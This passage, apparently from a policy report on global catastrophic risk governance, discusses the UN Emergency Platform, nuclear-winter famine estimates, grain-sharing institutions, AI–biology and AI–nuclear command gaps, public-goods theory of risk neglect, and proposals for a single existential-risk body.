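The Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) is the closest thing to a coordinator after a disaster. Its head, the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, divides the work by sector. The WHO leads on health, for example, and the World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization lead on food. OCHA staff then estimate the cost of the response and appeal to donors. This system has worked tolerably well after earthquakes and in many wars.

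But it depends on unharmed countries helping the others. After a global catastrophe, the usual donors would have hungry citizens of their own. Ponzio and colleagues report that even in 2025, with no such catastrophe, donors provided $27.60 billion, about 61% of the $45.48 billion that humanitarian agencies needed.

### The Emergency Platform

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "Emergency Platform" in his September 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*. It would start automatically in any sufficiently large crisis, whatever the cause, and bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and scientists. It would not be a permanent organisation. The Stimson Center (2024), an American research institute, links the idea to wider calls for the UN to do more to coordinate aid after COVID-19, the rise in living costs and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

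Member states broadly liked the idea in early discussions, but they asked what would trigger the platform, who would belong to it, who would pay and how it would avoid duplicating other bodies. Guterres answered in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). The procedure would run as follows:

1. The Secretary-General consults the president of the General Assembly, the affected countries, the relevant agencies and, where appropriate, the president of the Security Council.
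2. He decides whether the crisis is severe, widespread and complex enough, and whether an existing body could manage it.
3. If he convenes the platform, agencies lend it staff from a list prepared in advance.
4. Participants promise money, expertise or changes of policy, and he presses them to keep their promises.
5. The platform closes after a fixed period unless he extends it.

The proposal still used the word "automatically", although the Secretary-General would decide each time whether to activate the platform. His list of seven kinds of shock that might justify it included pandemics, cyberattacks, events in outer space and unforeseen shocks, but not nuclear war.

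Some governments disliked letting one official declare and prolong an emergency, and worried about interference in their affairs. The German journalist Häring attacked the plan on the same grounds in *UN Secretary-General is asking for authority to call a global emergency*. These fears seem exaggerated. Guterres could have called meetings and embarrassed people who broke their promises, but not given orders to governments. Agencies would have reported to him on their part in the response while remaining accountable to their own members.

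The worry about duplication was better founded. In 2014 the Secretary-General created a special UN mission for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, bypassing the usual humanitarian arrangements. In 2015 a panel that reviewed the WHO's response advised against creating a full UN mission in future health emergencies.

World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, a long list of promises about international cooperation, in September 2024. By the third draft, quoted by Häring, negotiators had already dropped the standing authority and asked the Secretary-General only to present procedures for emergency platforms, which member states would then consider. In the final text, on the United Nations' *Action 54(a)* page, they dropped the platforms too and asked him to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response "within existing authorities". He must consult member states and avoid duplicating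 the work of agencies that already handle emergencies.

According to the same page, UN officials set up an internal task team by the end of April 2025, and by the end of June they had written a short paper that defined terms and mapped existing arrangements. Consultations with member states were due in the last quarter of 2025. The page lists no agreed procedure.

Ponzio and colleagues track this promise with four indicators. They rate one as substantive progress, one as minimal progress and two as regression. Because all four indicators are sums of money, such as grants from the Pandemic Fund, the UN's adoption of a good emergency plan would not in itself change any of the ratings.

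The loss of the platform matters less than it may seem, because a Secretary-General can still call people together. In April 2022 Guterres created a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance on his own initiative, and the General Assembly welcomed it a month later. But the UN lacks a list of staff ready to move, an agreed test for when to start, and advance consent from the agencies, so people would have to settle all of this during the emergency. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so it will be up to his successor to try again before governments review the Pact in 2028.

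### Looking for risks nobody has named

Guterres also promised that the UN would get better at anticipating threats. A Futures Lab now helps UN staff practise foresight (the systematic study of possible futures), and the Global Risk Reports gather expert opinion. Neither is well suited to identifying new threats. The first Global Risk Report, for example, took its list of risks from existing reports, so a danger that none of them mentioned was unlikely to appear.

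The Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board did better with mirror life, a threat that doesn't exist yet. But working scientists discovered the danger, and the Board's paper came more than a year after their public warning. Future warnings will probably usually start the same way, since specialists see problems in their own field first. The UN could still help by deciding what should happen after such a warning. Asteroid astronomers know whom to tell and at what probability of impact, but a biologist or computer scientist with an alarming result can write to a journal, a government or the Board, and none of them has a duty to tell the others.

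### A smaller United Nations

The UN has less money for this work. Member states owed about $1.57 billion in regular dues at the end of 2025, according to Ponzio and colleagues, and the 2026 budget cut about 2,900 posts. Global Issues' *UN80 Initiative* (2026) puts the reduction at 21%. Total humanitarian funding, most of which is voluntary, fell by about a quarter between 2024 and 2025.

There is a case for some of the cuts, because UN80, the reform programme that accompanies them, aims for fewer separate departments, shared data and closer cooperation, which would narrow some coordination gaps. But Global Issues notes that member states have the final say on structural changes, and governments often defend the agencies they like or host. Posts can disappear much faster than mandates merge, which would leave the UN with the same number of bodies and fewer people to connect them. Coordinators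 are also easy to cut because donors cannot count the confusion a good planner prevents in the way they can count the meals an agency serves.

### Several years of weak sunlight

Hunger would be the main effect on people if smoke from a nuclear war, sulphur from a super-eruption or dust from an asteroid impact dimmed the sun. Rhodes and Kemp point out that people would face much the same effects in all three cases.

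The best-known estimates come from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and colleagues. They assumed an amount of soot for each of several possible nuclear wars, ran a climate model to find the cooling, and fed the results into models of crops and fisheries. Then they compared the remaining food with what people need. In the smallest war, calories from the crops they studied fell by an average of 7% over five years. In the largest, calories fell by about 90% within four years.

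| War modelled | Soot, million tonnes | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small warheads | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 small warheads | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger warheads | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 warheads | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

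The first war would fall short of the usual 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, and the second would pass it.

Newspapers tend to repeat only the worst figure, as Gutierrez (2026) did in November in *El devastador número de muertes que provocaría una guerra nuclear mundial*. That figure depends on Xia and colleagues' severe assumptions that international trade stops and that each country gives a minimum diet to as many people as it can and nothing to anyone else. In 2024 Morgan Rivers and colleagues found that continued trade, rationing, killing livestock to save grain, and unusual foods such as seaweed could prevent much of the famine, though these measures would require planning and working governments.

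The amount of smoke is even less certain. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the abstract of a Stanford University lecture by Brian Toon, lists the steps where errors can enter: the targets, how much material burns there, how high the smoke rises, how much of it rain removes, and how climate and crops respond. Toon thinks deaths from the changed environment and social breakdown could be ten times those from the blasts. He was one of Xia's co-authors, so his lecture isn't an independent check. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

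In 2025 researchers at Pennsylvania State University estimated that the smallest nuclear war they modelled would cut world maize production by 7% and the largest by 80%, close to the earlier results. Zachary McGraw and colleagues calculated in 2024 that even a volcanic super-eruption would probably cool the world by no more than about 1.5°C, a small fraction of the cooling in the worst nuclear case. The cooling depends on the size of the sulphur droplets, which nobody has measured for an eruption that large.

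The death tolls could be wrong by a factor of ten, but this matters less for planning because existing arrangements would be too small even for the smallest war in the table. The World Food Programme, the UN's emergency food agency, helped about 124 million people in 2024. The smallest war would leave twice as many without food, and the largest would leave 43 times as many.

### Who would share out the food?

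The world usually has about 900 million tonnes of cereals in store when new harvests begin, a little under a third of a year's use. Shared equally among 8.2 billion people, that is 110 kg each, enough for 2,100 calories a day for about six months if none goes to animal feed or fuel. But China holds roughly half of the grain, and many poor countries have enough for only a few weeks.

No international body can order a country to share its grain. Exporting governments would decide, and they have usually looked after their own voters first. When food prices rose between 2006 and 2008, several governments restricted rice exports, even though there was no real shortage of rice. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that such restrictions, together with importing countries' cuts to tariffs and other import barriers, caused 45% of the increase in the world price.

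World Trade Organization rules generally forbid export bans but allow temporary ones to relieve critical food shortages, which a loss of sunlight would cause. In 2022 members agreed to exempt food that the World Food Programme buys for humanitarian purposes from export restrictions, but they kept the right to protect their own food supply. The Security Council could perhaps order exports to continue, but Russia, the United States and France are major wheat exporters, and each could veto the order.

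Governments share information about food markets through the Agricultural Market Information System, which the G20, a group of large economies, created in 2011. Officials from its members can meet quickly if prices jump. But there is no worldwide arrangement for grain comparable to the one for oil. Members of the International Energy Agency that import oil must keep stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, and they can agree to release them together.

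International food sharing has a precedent. In 1942 Britain and the United States set up a Combined Food Board, which Canada later joined, to recommend how the Allies should divide scarce food. A larger international council did similar work during the shortages after the war. Both bodies relied on persuasion, and it helped that their members controlled much of the world's exports and shipping and were on the same side.

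Nick Ritchie argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026) that the effects of even a limited nuclear exchange could spread through food, water, power, trade and finance, and overwhelm governments just when people most needed them. Countries would find it easier to cooperate after a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, because none would have attacked another. They might also have years of warning before an asteroid impact, and could use that time to store food.

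### The finance platform launched at COP31

In November 2026 six UN agencies launched a Disaster Risk Financing Platform at the climate conference in Antalya. According to allAfrica, they aim to secure access to more than $3 billion by 2030 to protect 75 million people. Less than 2% of humanitarian money is arranged before a disaster. The agencies plan to pool data and work with insurers so that a forecast triggers payment before the flood or storm arrives. OCHA and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, already have policies of this kind. The World Food Programme has helped arrange nearly $211 million of cover this year for up to 9.6 million people.

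This is a sensible way to deal with the hazards that the Hindustan Times lists, such as floods, droughts and storms, but it would help very little after a loss of sunlight. At $250 a tonne, an ordinary price for wheat, $3 billion would buy 12 million tonnes before transport costs, enough basic calories for around 50 million people for a year. The price would soon rise, and if exporters closed their borders, there might be no wheat to buy. Insurance also depends on most customers not claiming at once. An insurer that covers both Kenya and Bangladesh can survive a drought in Kenya, but a loss of sunlight in both countries might ruin it. Many insurance contracts also exclude nuclear war.

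### Coverage of a loss of sunlight

The table applies the seven functions to a famine caused by several years of reduced sunlight, as matters stand in December 2026.

| Function | Who performs it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | The UN nuclear panel, due to report in 2027; university researchers | Partial. No body has the task of studying the common effects of all three causes (mandate gap) |
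| Make rules | The World Trade Organization | Weak. The rules allow export bans in a critical shortage (rule gap) |
| Verify | The Agricultural Market Information System | Partial. Members report stocks, but nobody inspects the stores (verification gap) |
| Enforce | Trade tribunals; in theory the Security Council | Very weak. Trade disputes take years, and major exporters have vetoes (enforcement gap) |
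| Warn | Asteroid astronomers; volcano observatories; national militaries | Very good for large asteroids, uneven for volcanoes, absent internationally for nuclear attack |
| Respond | The World Food Programme and OCHA | Far too small (capacity gap). No body has the task of dividing the world's food (mandate gap) |
| Recover | No specific body | Absent (mandate gap) |

### AI and biology

No single international body is responsible for loss of sunlight, because its causes vary even though its main effect is the same. Other threats lack a single responsible body because they combine two technologies, such as AI and biotechnology. Since 2025, leading AI companies have released some models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help people with little training make biological weapons. Researchers still disagree about how much the models would help such people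 in practice.

The institutions that deal with biological threats (the Biological Weapons Convention, the WHO and the companies that screen DNA orders) have only weak links to those that deal with AI (the UN panel, the European AI Office, the national testing institutes and the developers). The EU's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to assess risks from biological weapons, and some testing institutes employ biologists. The Nuclear Threat Initiative runs a forum where specialists from both fields meet. The convention's members are still negotiating a scientific mechanism that could study AI.

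Suppose one person asked an AI system worrying questions, ordered DNA from a supplier and later caused an outbreak. The AI company might notice the questions, the supplier might notice the order, and doctors would notice the patients, but no international body is responsible for connecting the three. Simply sharing data wouldn't solve this, because most people who ask about pathogens are students or scientists with a right to privacy, and detailed reports of what a model can do might themselves help an attacker. An AI company that found a serious new danger could at least have a named, confidential contact at the WHO, but no treaty requires this.

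### AI and nuclear command

The gap is wider for AI in the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. The Non-Proliferation Treaty concerns who has weapons, and the IAEA inspects civilian material, so neither covers the software that a nuclear power uses to command its forces. The UN's AI panel is not allowed to study military uses, and the talks on autonomous weapons concern conventional arms. The main link between work on AI and work on nuclear weapons is the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which studies both but can only advise.

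Some governments have made promises outside these bodies. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Russia has made no similar joint commitment. In late 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

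The promises also cover only the final decision. A president may make that decision in person and still rely on a program that has mistaken something harmless for missiles. Stanislav Petrov doubted his computer in 1983 partly because it reported so few missiles. An officer with a more persuasive system and only minutes to decide might believe a false alarm. AI could also reduce false alarms by combining evidence from more sensors, so a complete ban on AI in warning systems might not make anyone safer. Governments can't tell whether a rival's AI makes false alarms more or less likely, because no nuclear power lets outsiders examine its command systems.

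## Why the gaps arise and persist

A false alarm in one nuclear power's command system could harm every country, yet no international body checks for the danger. Economists have a standard explanation for gaps like this. The version that the Global Priorities Project gives runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety from existential risk benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it.
2. Each state weighs only its own share of the benefit against the cost.
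3. Much of the benefit goes to future people, who have no vote.
4. A catastrophe that has never happened teaches nobody a lesson.
5. States therefore do too little to reduce existential risk.

All four premises are partly true, but the second is doubtful for the richest states, which could do the most.

### Who would pay for safety?

A public good is something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett gives the example of star-gazing. If some households turn off their outdoor lights, everyone nearby sees meteors better, including people who left their lights on. A government can tax its citizens to pay for public goods such as defence, but there is no world government to tax states.

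Suppose a $10 billion programme would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and the catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, a little less than a year's global output. The expected gain is 0.001 × $100 trillion, or $100 billion, ten times the programme's cost. A state that would bear 25% of the loss gains $25 billion, so it would pay for the whole programme alone, but a state that would bear 4% gains only $4 billion and would not pay for it alone.

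Three states with 4% each could still share the cost, each paying about $3.3 billion for a gain of $4 billion. If one dropped out, the other two would cancel the programme, because their combined gain of $8 billion would be less than its cost. Each state therefore has a reason to stay. With four such states, any one could leave and expect the other three to carry on. Barrett argues more generally that small groups cooperate more easily, because a large group can seldom make a believable threat to stop when one member cheats.

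Even the state that receives 25% of the global gain would stop spending too early. If a second $10 billion cut the risk by another 0.03 percentage points, the world would gain $30 billion, but that state would gain only $7.5 billion, so it would refuse to pay.

The first premise doesn't hold for every kind of safety. A country can keep its vaccines and grain for its own people, so it has a selfish reason to store them. Free-riding therefore can't explain why so few governments store enough food for a year of weak sunlight. A nuclear power may also believe that its weapons make it safer, and so not regard disarmament as a benefit.

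The objection to the second premise is that a large state's own share of the benefit should already justify much more spending. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* estimates this benefit for the United States. It considers a $400 billion, ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and assumes the package would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. The benefit would exceed the cost even if foreign lives counted for nothing. If the package cost $1 trillion, the United States would need partners, because the cost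 would exceed the discounted benefit to Americans.

The 0.1-point figure is the weakest number because it is a judgement. At 0.06 points the gain would fall to about $388 billion, just below the cost. But Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values for most of the other numbers, and they think 0.5 points is a better estimate. If they are even roughly right, free-riding isn't the main reason the United States spends so little, because it is passing up measures whose domestic benefits alone would exceed their cost.

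### Future people and present voters

People who ignore a slow danger benefit from the savings, and later generations suffer the harm. *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta* (Maggi and Staiger, 2022) models a climate catastrophe in which countries harm each other and their own descendants. Governments can bargain over the harm to each other, but people who haven't been born can't take part in negotiations.

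This matters less for sudden catastrophes, which would kill voters too. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people alive in 2025. Governments also sometimes plan far ahead. The Global Priorities Project notes that some have considered periods of up to a million years when deciding how to store nuclear waste.

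Future people cannot vote, and this explains the gaps on climate change and recovery better than it explains the others. Much of the harm from today's emissions will come after today's voters have died. Shulman and Thornley point out that refuges meant to help civilisation rebuild would do little for people alive now, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives governments little reason to build them.

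Short terms in office probably do more damage when a threat is sudden. Shulman and Thornley combine published estimates into a risk of about 1.85% per decade from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. At that rate, a president who does nothing will very probably leave office before a catastrophe happens, and heavy spending on prevention will produce no visible benefit.

### Learning from disasters that haven't happened

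Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that people can't learn to manage rare catastrophes by living through one first, as they often do with the collapse of a shared fishery. He names three causes of neglect. People judge a danger by the examples they can remember, and rare catastrophes provide none. They grow numb as the number of victims rises. And the threat of punishment deters nobody if the disaster would destroy the courts or cost more than the culprit could ever pay.

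The Global Priorities Project describes a 1992 study of numbness to scale, in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88. This is only indirect evidence about how politicians respond to threats such as nuclear war, but it suggests that they may not treat a threat to eight billion people as much more urgent than one to eight million.

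The fourth premise is still too strong, because people can learn from events that hurt nobody. In 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter, and four years later NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide. The biologists who warned about mirror life had only theory to go on. Both cases fit Wiener's suggestion that experts worry more than the public about very rare dangers, although the public often worries more about familiar ones.

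### Barrett's kinds of public good

Free-riding weakens protection against some catastrophes more than others, so the gaps for asteroids and climate change differ. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett explains the difference by sorting global public goods according to whose effort decides success. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduces his classification and applies it to AI. The table matches the four main kinds of good to the threats.

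| Kind | Success depends on | Threat | Expected coverage | Coverage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The state or group that does most | Asteroids | Good, because one rich state gains enough to pay | Very good for finding large asteroids, weak on who decides about deflection |
| Weakest link | The state that does least | Engineered pathogens and mirror life | Good only if every state takes part | Very wide treaty membership, but no inspections |
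| Aggregate effort | The total of all states' efforts | Climate change | Poor, because each state can leave the work to others | Good science, but targets that each state chooses for itself |
| Mutual restraint | States not doing something | Nuclear weapons and advanced AI | Cheap to provide but hard to enforce | Many nuclear rules and few AI ones, with weak enforcement |

In Resources for the Future's *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, Barrett imagines that a huge asteroid will hit the Earth in 25 years. He is confident that somebody would pay to deflect it, because deflection takes only a "single best effort" and one country would gain enough to make that effort alone. NASA's large share of spending on detection supports his view.

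Volcanoes don't fit Barrett's account, because one rich country could pay for the satellite that volcanologists have long wanted, yet none had done so by 2022. Barrett puts solar geoengineering in the same class, but the problem there is that one country might do too much of it against the wishes of the others. His account is better at predicting whether somebody will pay than whether governments will agree on who may act.

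Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem: it had to succeed in every country, because one remaining outbreak could have spread the disease again. Eradication cost about $100 million more than controlling the disease, and by Barrett's figures it has since saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Even so, the campaign nearly failed because of wars and a lack of money.

Like eradicating smallpox, which depended on the last country to finish, preventing an engineered pandemic depends on the least careful laboratory, but countries have weaker incentives to do their part. Eradication let every country stop vaccinating, so even the last one had a strong reason to finish, whereas laboratory safety measures can never stop. Barrett expects each country to spend too little on preventing a biological attack, because it can't rely on the others, and to prefer measures that limit the damage at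 home, such as stockpiling vaccine.

Climate change is a good example of an aggregate effort problem. If only a few countries cut their emissions, some of their heavy industry may move abroad and pollute there. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes an experiment in which players pledged chips to avert a shared catastrophe and could name and shame each other. Most gave less than they had promised, and barely more than they would have given without the shaming.

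Barrett thinks uncertainty about the tipping point is a large part of the problem. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, he argues that if states knew exactly where it lay and had a great deal to lose, a treaty could easily get them to stop short of it, because each would know that its own failure might push the world past it. When nobody knows where it is, he writes in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* (2012), states may choose too weak a target, pledge less than that target requires and then do less than they pledged. Under the Paris Agreement, pledges do fall short of the target, and policies fall short of the pledges.

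However, protecting the ozone layer was also an aggregate effort, and it succeeded. Barrett attributes this success to the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries that didn't join. In a review of his book, Anomaly (2009) calls this explanation plausible but incomplete, because ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not, so governments could afford a strict treaty on the chemicals but not on fossil fuels. That seems right, and it means that predicting coverage requires knowing the cost of providing a public good as well as what kind of public good it is.

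Mutual restraint, such as not testing or using a weapon, doesn't take much money, but it does require states to trust each other. This matches the nuclear record, in which inspectors are ready to work but governments won't let them in.

AI Impacts assumed that governments would lead AI development, and it divided the problem in two. It expected that some country would probably pay for research on making AI safe if there were no race, since one country's best effort would be enough. Getting countries not to use AI to dominate everyone else would be much harder, because it required mutual restraint. Companies have led development instead, but the forecast was still fairly good, since governments have cooperated on research far more readily than on limits.

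The classification works better for functions than for whole threats. Scientific assessment is usually a single best effort, since one good study can serve everybody, while a ban requires restraint from many states. This difference would explain why assessment is among the better-covered functions for most threats.

### Rivalry and sovereignty

Many diplomats would blame great-power rivalry before free-riding. Russia voted for UN sanctions on North Korea for years, then in 2024 vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored them. Free-riding can't explain that timing, because the world's interest in monitoring hadn't changed, but rivalry can, because Russia's relations with the West had collapsed over Ukraine.

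Rival states sometimes cooperate against a common danger. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox. It donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American led the campaign from 1967. Neither side could have gained an advantage over the other from the disease's survival. Rivalry probably does the most harm where a safety measure would also limit a state's power, as inspections of warheads or AI laboratories would, and it has little to do with the neglect of volcanoes.

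Governments may also refuse outside control when no rival is involved. China hid the SARS outbreak in 2003 without breaking any international rule, because the health regulations then required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. But members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including China, Russia and the United States, let international inspectors into their chemical plants.

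### Building after the disaster

States often create institutions in response to the last catastrophe, as they did with the nuclear accident convention after Chernobyl. Because governments design these bodies for events that people have survived, many can handle moderate disasters but not extreme ones.

A disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for governments to close a gap. In 1967 they banned nuclear weapons from orbit before anyone had put one there. This was easier because no military had to give up a weapon it already relied on. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but the main treaty negotiated in response still isn't in force.

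### Commercial interests

The costs of climate policy fall heavily on fossil fuel producers, who either pass them on to consumers or lobby against the policy, according to *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper. A few companies with a lot to lose will usually lobby harder than millions of people who would each gain a little. The paper adds that states that credibly want to act tend to have little fossil fuel of their own, as in much of Europe.

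But companies don't always oppose controls. In 1997 the main American chemical industry association urged the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, although its members would have to admit inspectors. If the United States had stayed out, they would have faced trade restrictions. Company opposition also doesn't explain the gaps in preparing for a super-eruption, because hardly any business would lose money from better monitoring.

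### Doubt about the risk

Some governments do little because their leaders don't believe the danger is real. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in 2025 that climate change was a "con job", and a few months later he ordered the United States out of the climate convention. Experts also disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, which gives cautious officials a reason to wait.

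But belief in a danger isn't enough to make governments act. In January 2022 the five recognised nuclear powers declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Four years later the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired without a replacement. In *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, Barrett (2016) uses simple game theory to show that rational players can make a catastrophe certain even when they would all be better off avoiding it. Better evidence about a threat would therefore help most where doubt is the main obstacle, as it may be with AI, and much less where each government is waiting for a rival to disarm first.

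## Proposals to close the gaps, and whether one body should do it

If governments hold back because each is waiting for a rival, one remedy would be an organisation with authority over all of them. The argument for a single body on existential risk runs roughly as follows:

1. The threats share causes and consequences.
2. Separate bodies miss dangers that fall between them.
3. One body could compare the threats and direct money to the worst.
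4. States should therefore create one body for existential risk.

The first three premises are all partly true, but they justify a modest office much better than a world authority.

### Do the threats belong together?

The consequences of these threats have more in common than their causes. Stauffer and colleagues found that the hazards most likely to escalate tend to grow exponentially, cross borders and overwhelm emergency services. But hazards with similar traits can require different experts. An inspector trained to account for plutonium, for example, can't tell whether a virus came from a laboratory. One body could reasonably handle plans for food and recovery, because the same plans can apply to several threats, but that doesn't justify merging the inspectors.

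Separate bodies sometimes miss a danger because each sees only part of it. For example, an AI company, a DNA supplier and a doctor could each see part of the same attack. But merging bodies may only move the boundaries inside one organisation. In 2003 the United States combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, partly because agencies had failed to share what they knew before the attacks of September 2001. Two years later the department's disaster agency responded badly to Hurricane Katrina, and many critics said the merger had weakened it.

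Comparing threats would be useful because nobody is now responsible for judging whether the world spends too much on asteroids and too little on volcanoes. But any ranking would be very rough. Toby Ord's and John Halstead's estimates of the risk from climate change differ by a factor of a hundred, though Halstead's covers only indirect risk. A budget based on these figures would depend heavily on whose estimate the body accepted. Comparing threats takes only analysts and a publisher, so the body doing it would not need power over governments.

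### The risks of a single body

In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement, but it stayed in the asteroid groups. If one body had handled all three threats, the same decision might have ended American cooperation on asteroids too. Similarly, a veto in that body could block work on all three. Supporters could answer that a single body would discourage countries from leaving, because a government that left over the climate rules would also lose its say on pandemics. That might keep small countries in, but it probably wouldn't keep the United States, which has already given up its vote at the WHO.

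A body able to stop any dangerous experiment would need to enter any laboratory and overrule any government. A faction that captured this body could use those powers against its opponents, and a permanent dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe under the broader definition. States could limit the danger by letting officials inspect and report but not give orders, as they do with the IAEA, but that would leave the enforcement gap open.

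Negotiation would also be slow. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a protocol against blinding laser weapons, a fairly small change to the law of war that took 12 years from first proposal to entry into force. Amending the UN Charter to create a stronger body would be harder still and might never happen, because two thirds of member states must ratify an amendment, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The General Assembly could create an office fairly soon by a vote, but that office couldn't give governments orders.

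### Ord's case for a lasting institution

The best-known proposal for a strong body is Ord's (2022) essay *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?*, in the UN's Human Development Report for 2021/2022. Ord says humanity has two tasks, which he compares to firefighting in remarks quoted by Vox. He says people must put out the fires already burning, then create fire brigades and safety codes so that the risk "stays low forever".

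He wants the arrangements to last because a single reduction in risk isn't enough for long-term survival. The risk has to keep falling. If the risk of an existential catastrophe is 10% in every century, the chance of surviving 20 centuries is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and the chance falls towards zero over longer periods. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81%. Agreements that expire, as New START did, can't ensure that the risk keeps falling.

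Ord thinks the institution would need wide powers to intervene, because every country wants to stop others' dangerous research but none wants foreigners controlling its own. Vox compares it to the IAEA with a far broader remit. Ord concedes there is "not sufficient buy-in at the moment", but thinks this may change over years or decades. The Vox reporter doubts that anything short of a catastrophe would change it.

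The reporter is probably right about a body with authority over national research. But Ord's argument supports permanence more strongly than it supports a single institution. Several lasting bodies could also keep the risk low, and one could fail without causing the others to fail.

### Many linked bodies

The main alternative is to keep the specialised bodies and connect them through shared data, joint exercises and liaison staff. The health, food and animal agencies already do this for diseases that pass between animals and people. Each body can have its own members and voting rules, so a dispute over one threat needn't stop work on another.

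Links between bodies have weaknesses too. Governments can take a problem to whichever forum suits them, and small countries can't afford to send experts to every meeting. The coordinator may also be too weak. Rhodes and Kemp found that the UN Environment Programme, which is supposed to coordinate the UN's environmental treaties, has struggled to do so for lack of resources. Links also can't supply powers that no body has. For example, closer contact with the WHO would not give the Biological Weapons Convention's staff the right to inspect laboratories.

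Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, object to central control for a more general reason. They describe the world as a "complex adaptive network", in which people, economies and ecosystems react to each other and a small change can spread throughout it. Officials can't reliably predict such a system, and their own decisions change it. During COVID-19, for example, overconfident official advice made some people distrust later advice. That distrust helped the virus spread and led to stricter rules and more protest.

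They list five conditions that any system for governing catastrophic risks must meet:

- **Recognition:** officials accept that certainty and full control are usually impossible.
- **Flexibility and speed:** they can change course quickly.
- **Integrated monitoring and action:** the people who watch for danger are connected to the people who can act.
- **Cooperation and coordination:** individuals, groups and states work together.
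- **Resilience and preparedness:** societies invest before the event in coping with surprises.

Fisher and Sandberg scored 14 proposed approaches and judged that only three clearly met all five conditions. Dispersing authority and coordinating existing institutions each met one, so their scores don't favour loosely linked bodies either. One of the three, "dynamic adaptive policy pathways", means planning several courses of action in advance and agreeing what would make officials switch between them. London's flood plan works similarly. Officials track the sea level and other signs, and in 2023 they brought forward the date for raising some river defences from 2065 to 2050.

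The five conditions are sensible but hard to apply. The scores are two people's judgement, and most of the approaches are planning methods rather than designs for an institution with members and a budget. The conditions also don't establish who should be able to inspect a weapons laboratory.

### Which gaps the narrower proposals would close

Most reformers ask for less than a world authority. The table shows what each of the main proposals could achieve.

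| Proposal | Gap it would narrow | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A UN office for existential risk | Coordination gap | Verification and enforcement |
| Treaties that tighten at agreed warning signs | Rule gap for extreme cases | Threats that give no warning |
| Stronger UN foresight | Mandate gap in assessing new threats | Anyone's duty to act on the findings |
| Rules for solar geoengineering research | Rule gap | Use by a determined government |
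| Exercises for engineered pandemics | Coordination and capacity gaps | Paying for the supplies an exercise shows are missing |
| A UN envoy for future generations | None directly, but the envoy could press governments to act | Everything that needs authority |

Rhodes and Kemp are cautious about creating a coordinating body for the whole UN system. They think it could be useful if work on one threat turns out to make another worse, and they want more research on that question first. They also want the UN to get better at foresight. National governments, research institutes, science academies and professional organisations already study future threats, and Rhodes and Kemp suggest collecting the results so that analysts can compare them across countries and over time.

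### Treaties with a trigger

The Global Challenges Foundation wants institutions that can "sense early warnings, act before certainty". As one way to do this, Rhodes and Kemp propose exploring a "tail risk treaty", whose members would agree now on duties that begin only when a warning sign appears. They mainly have environmental threats in mind. The following example uses the Atlantic circulation, which instruments near 26° north have measured since 2004.

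Negotiators would first have to choose a threshold. In 2009 and 2010 the flow dropped by about 30%, then recovered, so a trigger based on one year's figures could have caused a false alarm. A ten-year average would avoid that but might delay a real alarm by years. Negotiators could also look for "critical slowing down", the tendency of some systems to recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point.

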